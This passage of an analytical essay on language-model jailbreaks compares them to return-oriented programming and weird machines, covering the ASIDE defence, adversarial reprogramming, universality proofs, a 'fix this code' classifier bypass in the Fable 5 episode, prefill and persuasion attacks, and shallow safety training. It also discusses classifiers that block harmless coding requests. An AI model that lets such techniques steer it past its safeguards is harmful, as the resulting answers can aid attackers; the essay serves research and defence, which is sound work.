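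The stack is a closer match for the prompt. The attacker's stack holds both the gadgets' addresses and the numbers they work on, just as the inflation prompt mixed instructions with fragments of text. But one wrong byte in an address sends the processor to the wrong place, while a prompt usually still works with a typo or different wording. Prompts are therefore much easier to write than return-oriented programs, and the same program can be written as many different prompts.

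### The payload

The payload is the part of an attack that does what the attacker ultimately wants. Oh compares a direct harmful request to shellcode, machine code that an attacker would inject if memory protection did not stop it. In both cases, the defender blocks the obvious approach, so the attacker looks for another.

A successful software exploit often gives an attacker control of the computer, but a jailbreak only gets the user an answer from the same network, which is still running on the developer's servers. The damage can go further if the model is an agent, because other software then acts on its output.

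A processor running a return-oriented program only copies, adds and compares numbers, so nothing in it needs to represent the attacker's goal. A language model, however, has to combine the pieces of a request into something it can answer. In the inflation example, the complete request appeared in ChatGPT's output. Defenders therefore have an opportunity that memory protection never offered, because they may be able to detect the combined request in the model's activations or its answer. Anthropic's output classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it. Such a check can still fail if the main model is more capable than the classifier and can process text that the classifier cannot.

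### Memory protection

W⊕X relies on a boundary between code and data, and researchers have tried to give language models a similar one. A model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the token comes from an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "delete" then has a different embedding in an email than in a command. Further training on ordinary examples teaches the model to use this difference.

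To test the method, Zverev and colleagues planted unrelated instructions either among a model's real instructions or in its data. A model scored well if it followed them only in the first case. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with standard versions that marked instructions and data with special tokens. Averaged across models, it cut the success rate of prompt injections from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test and from 45% to 36% in another. Unlike W⊕X, which is a strict rule, ASIDE only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in its data.

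Role markers alone are a weak boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that, in a harmless conversation about gardening, a model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the text more than its role markers.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop jailbreaks, because a chatbot's user is allowed to give instructions. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for systems, such as email programs, where the developer knows in advance which text is data. They did not address general-purpose chatbots.

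A classifier is therefore the better counterpart to W⊕X, but W⊕X depends only on where bytes are stored, while a classifier estimates whether content is allowed. A classifier can misjudge even a direct request, and then the attacker needs no chain. It can also read all the pieces of a prompt together, so the blind spot Oh describes is most serious when the pieces arrive in separate requests.

### Crashes

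A mistake in a return-oriented program often makes the processor jump to an address with no valid code, and the operating system stops the program. A language model can compute probabilities for the next token after any sequence of tokens, so a failed jailbreak produces a refusal, an irrelevant answer or a wrong one instead of a crash.

Developers can log refusals, as they can crashes, and look for users who cause many. A wrong answer that reads well is harder to detect. The developer may count it as a successful jailbreak, and a user without expertise may believe it. Dullien prefers to stop a program once it enters a weird state, but how to do this with a language model is unclear, because no memory fault marks when a conversation has gone wrong.

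### Reprogramming a network through its input

The idea that an input can act as a program for a neural network is older than chatbots. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them do other tasks without changing the networks.

One task was to count squares. The researchers placed a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a coloured pattern. They then let each of the first ten categories stand for a number, so that an answer of "white shark", for example, meant three squares. An optimisation procedure adjusted the pattern until the network's answers matched the correct counts. The finished pattern worked for new pictures too, and Elsayed and colleagues called it an adversarial program. In their notation,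 the attacker wants to compute some function g using a network f that computes something else:

h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

Here h_f adds the border to the small picture x, and h_g translates the network's answer.

The six networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. With other patterns, they recognised handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small colour photographs into ten new categories with 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 97% when the researchers made them unrecognisable by scrambling their pixels, so the networks were not just relying on a resemblance between the digits and their training photographs.

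The experiment also shows what a network needs for its input to work as a program. In a purely linear model, the output is a weighted sum, and the data x and the program θ contribute separately:

output = v_x · x + v_θ · θ

In a linear network, the program can only add a constant that favours one answer, so it cannot change how the model processes the data. Reprogramming requires a nonlinear network, in which the effect of one part of the input depends on another part. Language models meet this condition, since the words "translate this" change what the model does with the sentence that follows.

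Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their networks could be seen as behaving like weird machines, and compared the attack to parasitic computing. Under Dullien's definition, parasitic computing is the better comparison, because the networks performed their usual calculations and the attacker never gained access to the computer running them. Elsayed and colleagues also suggested that attackers might get a network with memory to perform a few simple operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, and then combine them into larger programs. Their suggestion resembles the later idea of chaining a language model's abilities.

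Reprogramming does not always succeed. When the networks had random weights instead of trained ones, five of the six recognised digits with only 10% to 45% accuracy, although the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether the random networks were not flexible enough or the optimisation had failed to find a good pattern. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still described when and why the attack works as "largely a mystery". One analysis, summarised in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), found that success depends on how strongly and consistently the network's output responds to small changes in the input.

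The original experiment required access to the network's parameters. Later researchers reprogrammed networks using only queries, and *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to networks that classify text. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), nccdavid of the security firm NCC Group considered such attacks difficult to carry out outside academic settings. Chatbots removed much of this difficulty because their users can write a program in ordinary language.

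### Prompting as universal computation

Theorists have since proved that prompts can make a language model compute anything a computer can, given enough time and memory. The proofs rest on different assumptions about the model.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. For a function φ, a prompt π_φ and any input x:

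readout(generate(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

The dot joins the prompt to the input. Tokenize and readout are simple translations into and out of the network's tokens. The network stays the same for every function, and only the prompt changes. The network is finite, so it cannot have memorised all of the infinitely many functions. The prompt cannot just list the answers either, because it is also finite and there may be infinitely many possible inputs.

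The proof describes how to build the network. Its prompt is a list of very simple instructions, such as "write a 1", "move left" and "jump to another instruction if this cell holds a 0". The network carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output. It then computes from this record what is in memory and which instruction comes next, so in this artificial network the text takes the place of an instruction pointer. Without a written record of intermediate steps, a transformer of this kind cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

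Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They relied on a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963. It reads the symbols at the front of a string, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol:

```
Rule      a b --> c
Before    a b d e
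After     b d e c
```

The string serves as memory and works like a queue. Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can simulate any computer. They put the rules in Gemini's system prompt and checked that the model applied every one correctly. Since the system only applies these rules repeatedly, this check was enough to prove that Gemini could run any program.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the proof for Llama 4, a model from Meta. It also showed that networks with random weights are universal above a minimum size, which varied with the type of network. These untrained networks could not follow written rules, so the researchers trained separate small networks to translate each symbol into an input that produced the right response.

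| Proof | Network | Precision and choice of tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | A transformer with weights constructed for the proof | Exact arithmetic, attention only to the best-matching earlier tokens, and always the top-scoring next token | Unlimited written steps |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro with its real weights | The model as released, with all randomness switched off | A string of unlimited length, which the model sees two symbols at a time |
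| Lewandowski and colleagues | Llama 4 with its real weights, and several untrained networks | All randomness switched off | A string of unlimited length, which the model sees two symbols at a time |

Qiu and colleagues also showed that their network does not need exact arithmetic. For an input of length n and a computation of t(n) steps, the number of bits of precision it needs grows only in proportion to log(n + t(n)). Because this number keeps growing, no fixed precision is enough for every computation.

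The proofs for real models need software that gives the model the front of a string and adds its answer to the far end. Ordinary chat software instead gives the model the most recent text to continue. The model must also be able to answer with two symbols at once, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system would be limited to computations that fit in a fixed amount of memory.

### Why universality does not show an exploit

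Dullien's objection to using Turing-completeness as a test of exploitability applies to prompts, because a user who makes a chatbot do arithmetic in an awkward way has not violated any security property.

The proofs also require the user to supply the program. The prompt in Qiu and colleagues' theorem contains complete instructions for the function, and Gemini's system prompt contained all 2,027 rules. Someone who can write such instructions can run them on a laptop. People who jailbreak a chatbot usually want knowledge or skill they lack, and universality does not provide it. In the simplest case, a user can make a model produce almost any sentence by asking it to copy that sentence, but the user learns nothing from the result.

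Universality is also too common to explain jailbreaks. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that, with their way of running a model, even a table that looks up the next symbol from the previous three can simulate any computer. Neither such a table nor a network with random weights has dangerous knowledge to reveal or safeguards to get past.

The proofs also don't cover models that might refuse. They show that some prompt exists for every computation, but not that a user could find a prompt that makes a well-guarded model reveal information it has learned.

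Lewandowski and colleagues suggest programmability as a more useful concept. They define it as how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, and argue that training increases it without adding any computing power. This fits the inflation example, which anyone who reads English could have written. The concept also describes the developer's problem well, since instruction training makes a model easier to program for almost every task, while refusal training is meant to make it harder to program for a few. A jailbreak is evidence that the model is still easy to program for one of those few tasks, using a different prompt.

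### Which kind of composition resembles return-oriented programming

In a return-oriented attack, the victim's processor combines the gadgets. Each gadget leaves its result in a register or in memory for the next one to use. Composition within a prompt works much the same way. ChatGPT received the inflation prompt once, joined the pieces itself and used the result in the next step.

When an attack is composed across several requests, the user links the steps. Oh compares the return instruction to what the attacker does between requests, but in return-oriented programming the victim's processor executes the returns. A model that answers separate requests is more like a software library that someone else's program calls in the normal way. Parasitic computing is a closer precedent, because there too the sender combined the results. Oh accepts that the model is not jailbroken in the traditional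 sense and is "being used correctly, one step at a time".

Composition across requests may not count as a jailbreak under the usual definition, since no single input makes the model produce anything forbidden. It can still cause harm. As with return-oriented programming, checking each piece separately may not reveal what the pieces do together. This applies even more strongly to composition across requests, because a classifier that sees only one request has no access to the others.

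The kind of composition depends on where the pieces are combined, not on the number of messages. Within a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages each time it answers, so it can combine something from the first message with something from the tenth. If the user starts a new conversation for every request, the combining has to happen outside those conversations. Many cases are mixed. For example, a user might collect several answers separately and then paste them into one prompt for the model to combine, where a classifier could see them all together.

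Composition across requests also requires more of the user, who has to divide the task into harmless parts and judge whether the answers are correct and fit together. That may take much of the expertise the user hoped to get from the model. This is less of an obstacle if another program or model can do the work, and Oh expects that attackers will be able to automate it.

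## Whether a model has an intended behaviour to depart from

Dullien's definition could cover jailbreaks if the intended machine were an assistant that always declines certain requests. A critic can reply that developers never specify what a model should do in every case, so nobody can say exactly when it has departed from its intended behaviour.

### The missing specification

Step by step, the objection is:

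1. A state is weird only in relation to an intended machine.
2. An intended machine has definite states and a rule that gives the right output for every input.
3. Developers convey what they want from a language model through examples and prose, which settle some inputs and leave others open.
4. For the open inputs, there is no fact about whether the model has entered a weird state, so the term "weird machine" applies to models only loosely.

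The first two premises follow from Dullien's definitions. Two people who disagree about whether the secret-keeping server has misbehaved can work out the answer from its rules.

The third premise is about refusal training. CNAS describes refusal as a decision boundary that the model approximates from its training data, and adds that no model generalises perfectly.

One objection is that a model can't miss a boundary that doesn't exist. This applies only to new requests on which the people who wrote and graded the examples would disagree, because the examples then fit many different boundaries and nobody has chosen between them. If those people would all give the same verdict and the model gives another, it has departed from an intended behaviour.

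### Ordinary software has gaps too

Most software also lacks a complete specification. Dullien calls the intended machine of any real program "only implicitly specified" and says programmers often have little or no specification to work from. Security researchers still discuss flaws without much difficulty because people usually agree about the cases that matter. They agree, for example, that typing a long name should not let a stranger take over a mail server. Developers likewise don't need a complete specification to know that a public chatbot should not explain in detail how to make a nerve agent. A prompt that gets it to do so makes the model depart from what its developer intended.

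This reply works less well for requests in the middle. Programming tools define much of what counts as correct behaviour, whatever the program is for. A buffer has a length, for example, and a return instruction should lead back to the function's caller. An investigator who finds a return address overwritten by user input knows that something has gone wrong without knowing what the program was supposed to do. A trained network offers few clues of this kind, so anyone who thinks it has gone wrong usually has to argue from the content of its answer.

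A language model also has no equivalent of the high-level program that Paykin and colleagues use in place of the intended machine. Its training code specifies how to produce the weights, but not which requests the finished model should decline.

### Defining a violation by inputs and outputs

A developer may be able to manage without states, since a security property can concern inputs and outputs alone, as the server's does. For a language model, a developer could require that an attacker who sends n messages has at most some small chance ε(n) of getting a forbidden answer:

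P[at least one of the n answers is forbidden] ≤ ε(n)

The formula looks like the one for the server, but it is much harder to apply. Comparing two numbers is enough to check whether the server has leaked the secret, whereas somebody has to judge whether an answer is forbidden.

Dullien also had an obvious value for the right-hand side, since even an attacker facing a perfect server can guess passwords. A language model has no such baseline. One candidate is what the attacker could get without the model, so that an answer would count as a violation only if it gave the user more than existing tools could. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak likewise scores low on capability gain if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing. But this baseline can change when a competitor releases a new model, so an answer that used to be a violation may stop being one even though the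 original model hasn't changed.

A property of this kind lets a developer say that the safeguards failed, but it does not show that a weird machine was involved. Suppose the states of the intended assistant are all the conversations it could have. A conversation containing a forbidden answer is then a weird state, because the intended assistant would never have given that answer. But by the time the model reaches this state, the violation has happened. Everything the user typed beforehand was input to the intended assistant, and Dullien considers it "obvious and unremarkable" that such input changes a machine's state.

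In the attack on the linked-list server, the flipped bit did no damage until the attacker programmed the weird machine. Many jailbreaks have no equivalent of this programming stage. A long conversation in which the model builds on its own earlier forbidden answers comes closer to having one.

Paykin and colleagues' definition looks more promising because it compares only behaviour, but one of their examples shows a weakness. A login function has its password, "weird", written into the code. If a program calls the function with a guess that is slightly too long, the error message runs on into neighbouring memory and prints the password. Paykin and colleagues do not count this as an exploit, because another program could have printed the same text without any overflow. Their test compares the printed text and ignores where it came from. Judging a jailbreak only by whether its answer was available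 elsewhere has the same weakness, since a safeguard can fail without causing any harm.

### Constitutions, usage policies and rewards

Developers do write some of their intentions down, and three kinds of document or rule could serve as the missing specification.

Some developers publish a long description of how their models should behave, known as a constitution or model spec. It usually combines a few fixed prohibitions with advice on weighing helpfulness against harm. A model that breaks a prohibition has clearly violated the specification, but careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was acceptable when the document leaves that to judgement.

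Deception makes it harder to say whether a model has departed from its intended behaviour. If the model should take the user's apparent purpose into account, a user who lies convincingly may get an answer that the document supports. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills a well-forged prescription has followed the rules of the profession, even though the customer has broken the law. By this standard, some successful jailbreaks would not be departures from intended behaviour.

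A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, so the customer is the one who violates it. Two people could send the same request and receive the same answer, yet only one might break the policy, because only one plans to attack somebody. Their intentions may not appear anywhere in the inputs or outputs, so a usage policy cannot supply a security property in Dullien's sense. Account monitoring comes closer because it covers more of what a person has asked, but it still relies on guessing what the person wants.

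Of the possible specifications of intended behaviour, the training reward is the most like a formal rule. Developers often train a second model that can score any answer, including answers to requests that nobody foresaw. But somebody still has to decide how low a score counts as a violation. Using the reward as the specification also makes every scoring mistake part of the specification. If the scoring model gives a harmful answer a higher score because it is polite and well organised, then the harmful answer is the intended one under this definition. Developers who find such a mistake correct the reward, which suggests that they were using it to stand for some other intention.

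### The Fable 5 episode

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about which of these standards to apply. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

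Because of these abilities, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones. Anthropic's example is finding security vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders need to do.

The most detailed public description of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic had sent her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but complied with a request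 to fix it. The researchers then took several more manual steps to produce scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic later reported that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may overlap, because a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw.

Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House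 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. But an official said that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed the government's approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

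Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and wrote that evening that it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration the company had reviewed identified a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over findings like this. The company later tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model.

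Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it says the government explicitly approved the release.

More seriously, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. If the suspicion was correct, the government had a stronger reason to act quickly, but that would not settle whether the model had malfunctioned.

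Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, and note that many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, with no known technical fix. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. By then, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that defenders needed the models and that other models could do similar work.

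On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day. Blocking this one technique was much less than officials had reportedly demanded.

### Did Fable 5 malfunction?

Moussouris told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended". *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that there was no jailbreak. If Anthropic intended Fable 5 to help people repair their code, the request to fix some code and the resulting patches were ordinary input and output.

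The request does count as a jailbreak in the usual sense, however, if judged by the purpose of the classifiers. The classifiers were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 carried one out.

Anthropic's position falls between the two. Axios reported that during the crisis, Anthropic officials told the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In its June 30 account, Anthropic calls the behaviour "a borderline case" and classes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far as "minor". A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies within the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful.

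These statements are consistent if the margin is only a means of keeping harmful abilities out of reach. The classifiers missed a request they should have caught, but those abilities stayed out of reach. Moussouris's description supports this. Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack without human help.

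The argument was hard to settle partly because the two sides wanted things that may be incompatible. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws, as Kahn explains. Anyone can see what changed by comparing the original code with the repaired version, so a model that repairs any code the public submits cannot also hide its flaws from the people who submit it.

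Dullien requires every security property to be a true statement about the intended machine. "Users never learn about flaws from Fable 5" cannot be true of a machine that also fixes their code, so it cannot be a security property of that machine. A developer who wants both has to give up some of the repairs or limit who can ask for them. Similarly, if a request to fix code counts as a bypass, only a model that does not fix flawed code could meet the reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass.

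Moussouris had warned at the start that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day.

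When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is one of the weaker models that Anthropic says could find the flaws in Amazon's report. For flaws like those, the new classifier may therefore change which model does the work more than it changes what the user can learn. It is hard to call this fixing a malfunction, because Anthropic narrowed what Fable 5 was supposed to do and moved some of its repair work to another model.

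### Exploit or misuse

The keynote talk *Mitigating Emergent Computation* summarises a principle from a 2017 paper by Bratus and colleagues that could help separate exploits from misuse. The principle is that exploit programming always violates one abstraction but fully obeys a lower one. An abstraction here is a simplified picture of a system that people rely on, such as the idea that each record in the server's list holds a password, a secret and an address. The attack on the linked list violated this abstraction, although the processor followed its rules throughout.

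Composition within a prompt can meet this condition. If a model combines several harmless abilities into a forbidden answer, it no longer behaves like an assistant that declines such requests, although the underlying network computes as it always does. Composition across requests can leave the intended behaviour intact, because the assistant gives only the answers it is supposed to give. The user is then misusing the intended machine without creating an unintended one inside the model.

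The verdict can change if the developer considers several answers together. Dullien's security properties apply to whole sequences of inputs and outputs, so a developer could forbid any account to collect all the parts of a dangerous procedure, even through individually harmless requests. A user who did so would violate a security property of the service as a whole, which includes its account monitoring, even though the model had answered each request correctly. Such a rule covers only what the service can observe, which excludes steps the user carries out by hand and answers from another company's model.

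Most of what the Amazon researchers reportedly did would count as misuse if an attacker had done it. Fixing code was a permitted task, and they carried out the later steps themselves. It is harder to dismiss the fact that Fable 5 refused one wording and accepted another, because the two requests called for much of the same work. A developer who wanted to block vulnerability searches would be right to call that a failure. But a classifier with its boundary in the wrong place is enough to explain it, without supposing that the researchers had found and programmed a hidden machine.

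The distinction affects how much a remedy takes away from legitimate users. Replacing the linked list with a flat array made Dullien's server slower, but honest users could still do everything they could before. A developer who prevents misuse of a language model by blocking a request also blocks people who make it for good reasons. For language models the difference is one of degree, since even classifiers aimed at plainly forbidden content block some harmless requests.

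When a request is equally useful to attackers and defenders, a developer may do better to control who can make it, as Anthropic did by reserving Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Another option, suggested by CNAS, is for the government to help secure likely targets if a jailbreak enables more people to carry out cyberattacks.

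## Other explanations of jailbreaks, and the evidence from inside models

A misplaced classifier boundary was enough to explain the Fable 5 finding. Researchers have also proposed several general explanations of jailbreaks that don't involve a hidden machine. In most of them, jailbreaks result from how developers train models. Others compare the model to a person under social pressure, or to an assistant who takes orders from the wrong people. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which jailbreaks will work and what will happen inside a model when one does.

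### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails for two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these objectives conflict, so that a refusal would violate a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model may internally represent the request as harmful and still comply, because the other objectives outweigh refusal.

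Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more material than safety training does. For example, a model may learn to read an unusual format that none of its safety examples used. It can then competently answer a harmful request in that format instead of refusing.

If jailbreaks work because a model's objectives compete, removing the conflict should bring refusals back, even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, jailbreaks should work best where the model's abilities go beyond its safety examples, and new safety examples should close those gaps.

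Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests from the developers' safety testing and on 317 others that neither model would answer directly. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. When they changed the instructions that were supposed to create a conflict, GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers.

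These results show that the two ideas are useful for finding jailbreaks, but they don't show what happened inside the models. Mismatched generalisation is also easy to apply after the fact, since a researcher can describe almost any successful prompt as unlike the safety examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time might succeed together. The weird-machine view also predicts that combinations will succeed, so a successful combination isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

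### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, noticed that refusals usually opened with the same few words. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases, and a Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase.

The researchers then took versions of these models without safety training and started their answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Models learn in pre-training that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear to work well while changing little beyond the first words of an answer.

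The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product, where h₁ is the answer's first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still 1. The model then seems safe until something gets it past the first token.

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained versions at each position k in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

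D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here π gives the probabilities for the next token after the request x and the earlier answer tokens y_<k. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

If this account is right, anything that gets a model past its usual opening should work as a jailbreak, and training the model to recover later in an answer should help against many kinds of attack. The researchers further trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to keep it useful.

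| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the first 5 to 40 tokens of the answer | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
| An automated search finds text to add to the prompt (two sets of requests) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| The attacker varies how the software picks tokens (two sets of requests) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The experiment is good evidence because it changed the supposed cause and the attacks became less effective. The model also remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 51.8%. But the automated search still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, so shallow training probably wasn't the only reason it worked.

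The models in this experiment are old and small, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow safety training as a known property of current models. However, when it trained a model to write an assessment of the request before answering, most of the difference from the untrained version appeared in that assessment. How deep safety training goes therefore depends on the training method.

### Reward misspecification

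Another account blames mistakes in the training reward. On this view, a jailbreak is a prompt x for which the reward R scores a harmful answer at least as high as a refusal:

R(x, harmful answer) ≥ R(x, refusal)

A developer could test this by scoring both the refusal and the compliant answer to prompts that have worked as jailbreaks. If the refusal gets the higher reward, the scoring was right and the model failed to learn to prefer the refusal for that prompt.

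Qi and colleagues describe a related problem in reinforcement learning, where developers score answers that the model itself has written. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes an answer that opens harmfully, so training has little chance to penalise what would come next. People who write example answers also rarely switch to a refusal halfway through. The score may be correct, but training rarely applies it where it would matter. This is better evidence for shallow safety training than for a wrong reward.

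### Persuasion

Some jailbreaks look more like persuasion than programming. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, including authority, shared identity and commitment (people's tendency to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to). For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times for each of six regulated substances on each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), for a total of 126,000 conversations.

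Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while liking raised it only from 19% to 26%. The reasoning that the models write before answering sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to influence them.

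Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to social cues, and that training on human ratings then rewards the models for being polite and cooperative. If they are right, techniques that work on people should work on models from different developers and require no technical skill. The results fit both predictions.

The effect was smaller than in a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), where persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The team attributes the difference to the preliminary study's older model, which did not reason before answering, and its easier request, to insult the user. But the preliminary study also asked about a drug, and persuasion raised compliance almost equally for both requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug (quoted in Schneier,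 *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, 2025). The choice of request therefore probably explains little of the difference.

For the newer study, the team picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so persuasion might have less effect on requests that models refuse almost every time. The commitment result may also have a simpler explanation than social pressure. The conversation already contained the model's answer to an easier request, and a model trained to continue text may carry on in the same way. Neither explanation involves a chain of abilities like the one in Kang and colleagues' inflation prompt.

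### The confusable deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that acts for someone who lacks them. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection this way. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

If this account is right, marking or filtering untrusted text will make attacks less likely to succeed but won't rule them out, and the damage will depend on what the model has permission to do. David C therefore advises developers to limit a model's actions with ordinary software, and to give it no more privileges than the source of the text it is processing has.

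The account applies less well to jailbreaks in general, since a chatbot's user already has the right to give instructions. It can explain jailbreaks in which the model treats the user's text as if it came from a source with more authority, such as the developer or the model's own reasoning.

### What to look for inside a model

At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often look for a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. They can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and they can add or remove it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

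Refusal might depend on a single switch. If so, the refusal signal inside the model would be off in every successful jailbreak, however much the wording differed, and turning it back on would restore the refusal. Return-oriented attacks that only switch off memory protection work in a similar way.

According to the weird-machine view, parts of the network do their ordinary jobs, such as decoding text or keeping a sentence grammatical, and produce a forbidden answer because of how they combine. This claim alone is too easy to satisfy, because a trained network has only its ordinary parts. In a stricter version, one part's result must become another part's input, and the safeguard must fail because the harm becomes apparent only after the parts combine. If this version is right, making the combination apparent earlier should restore the refusal.

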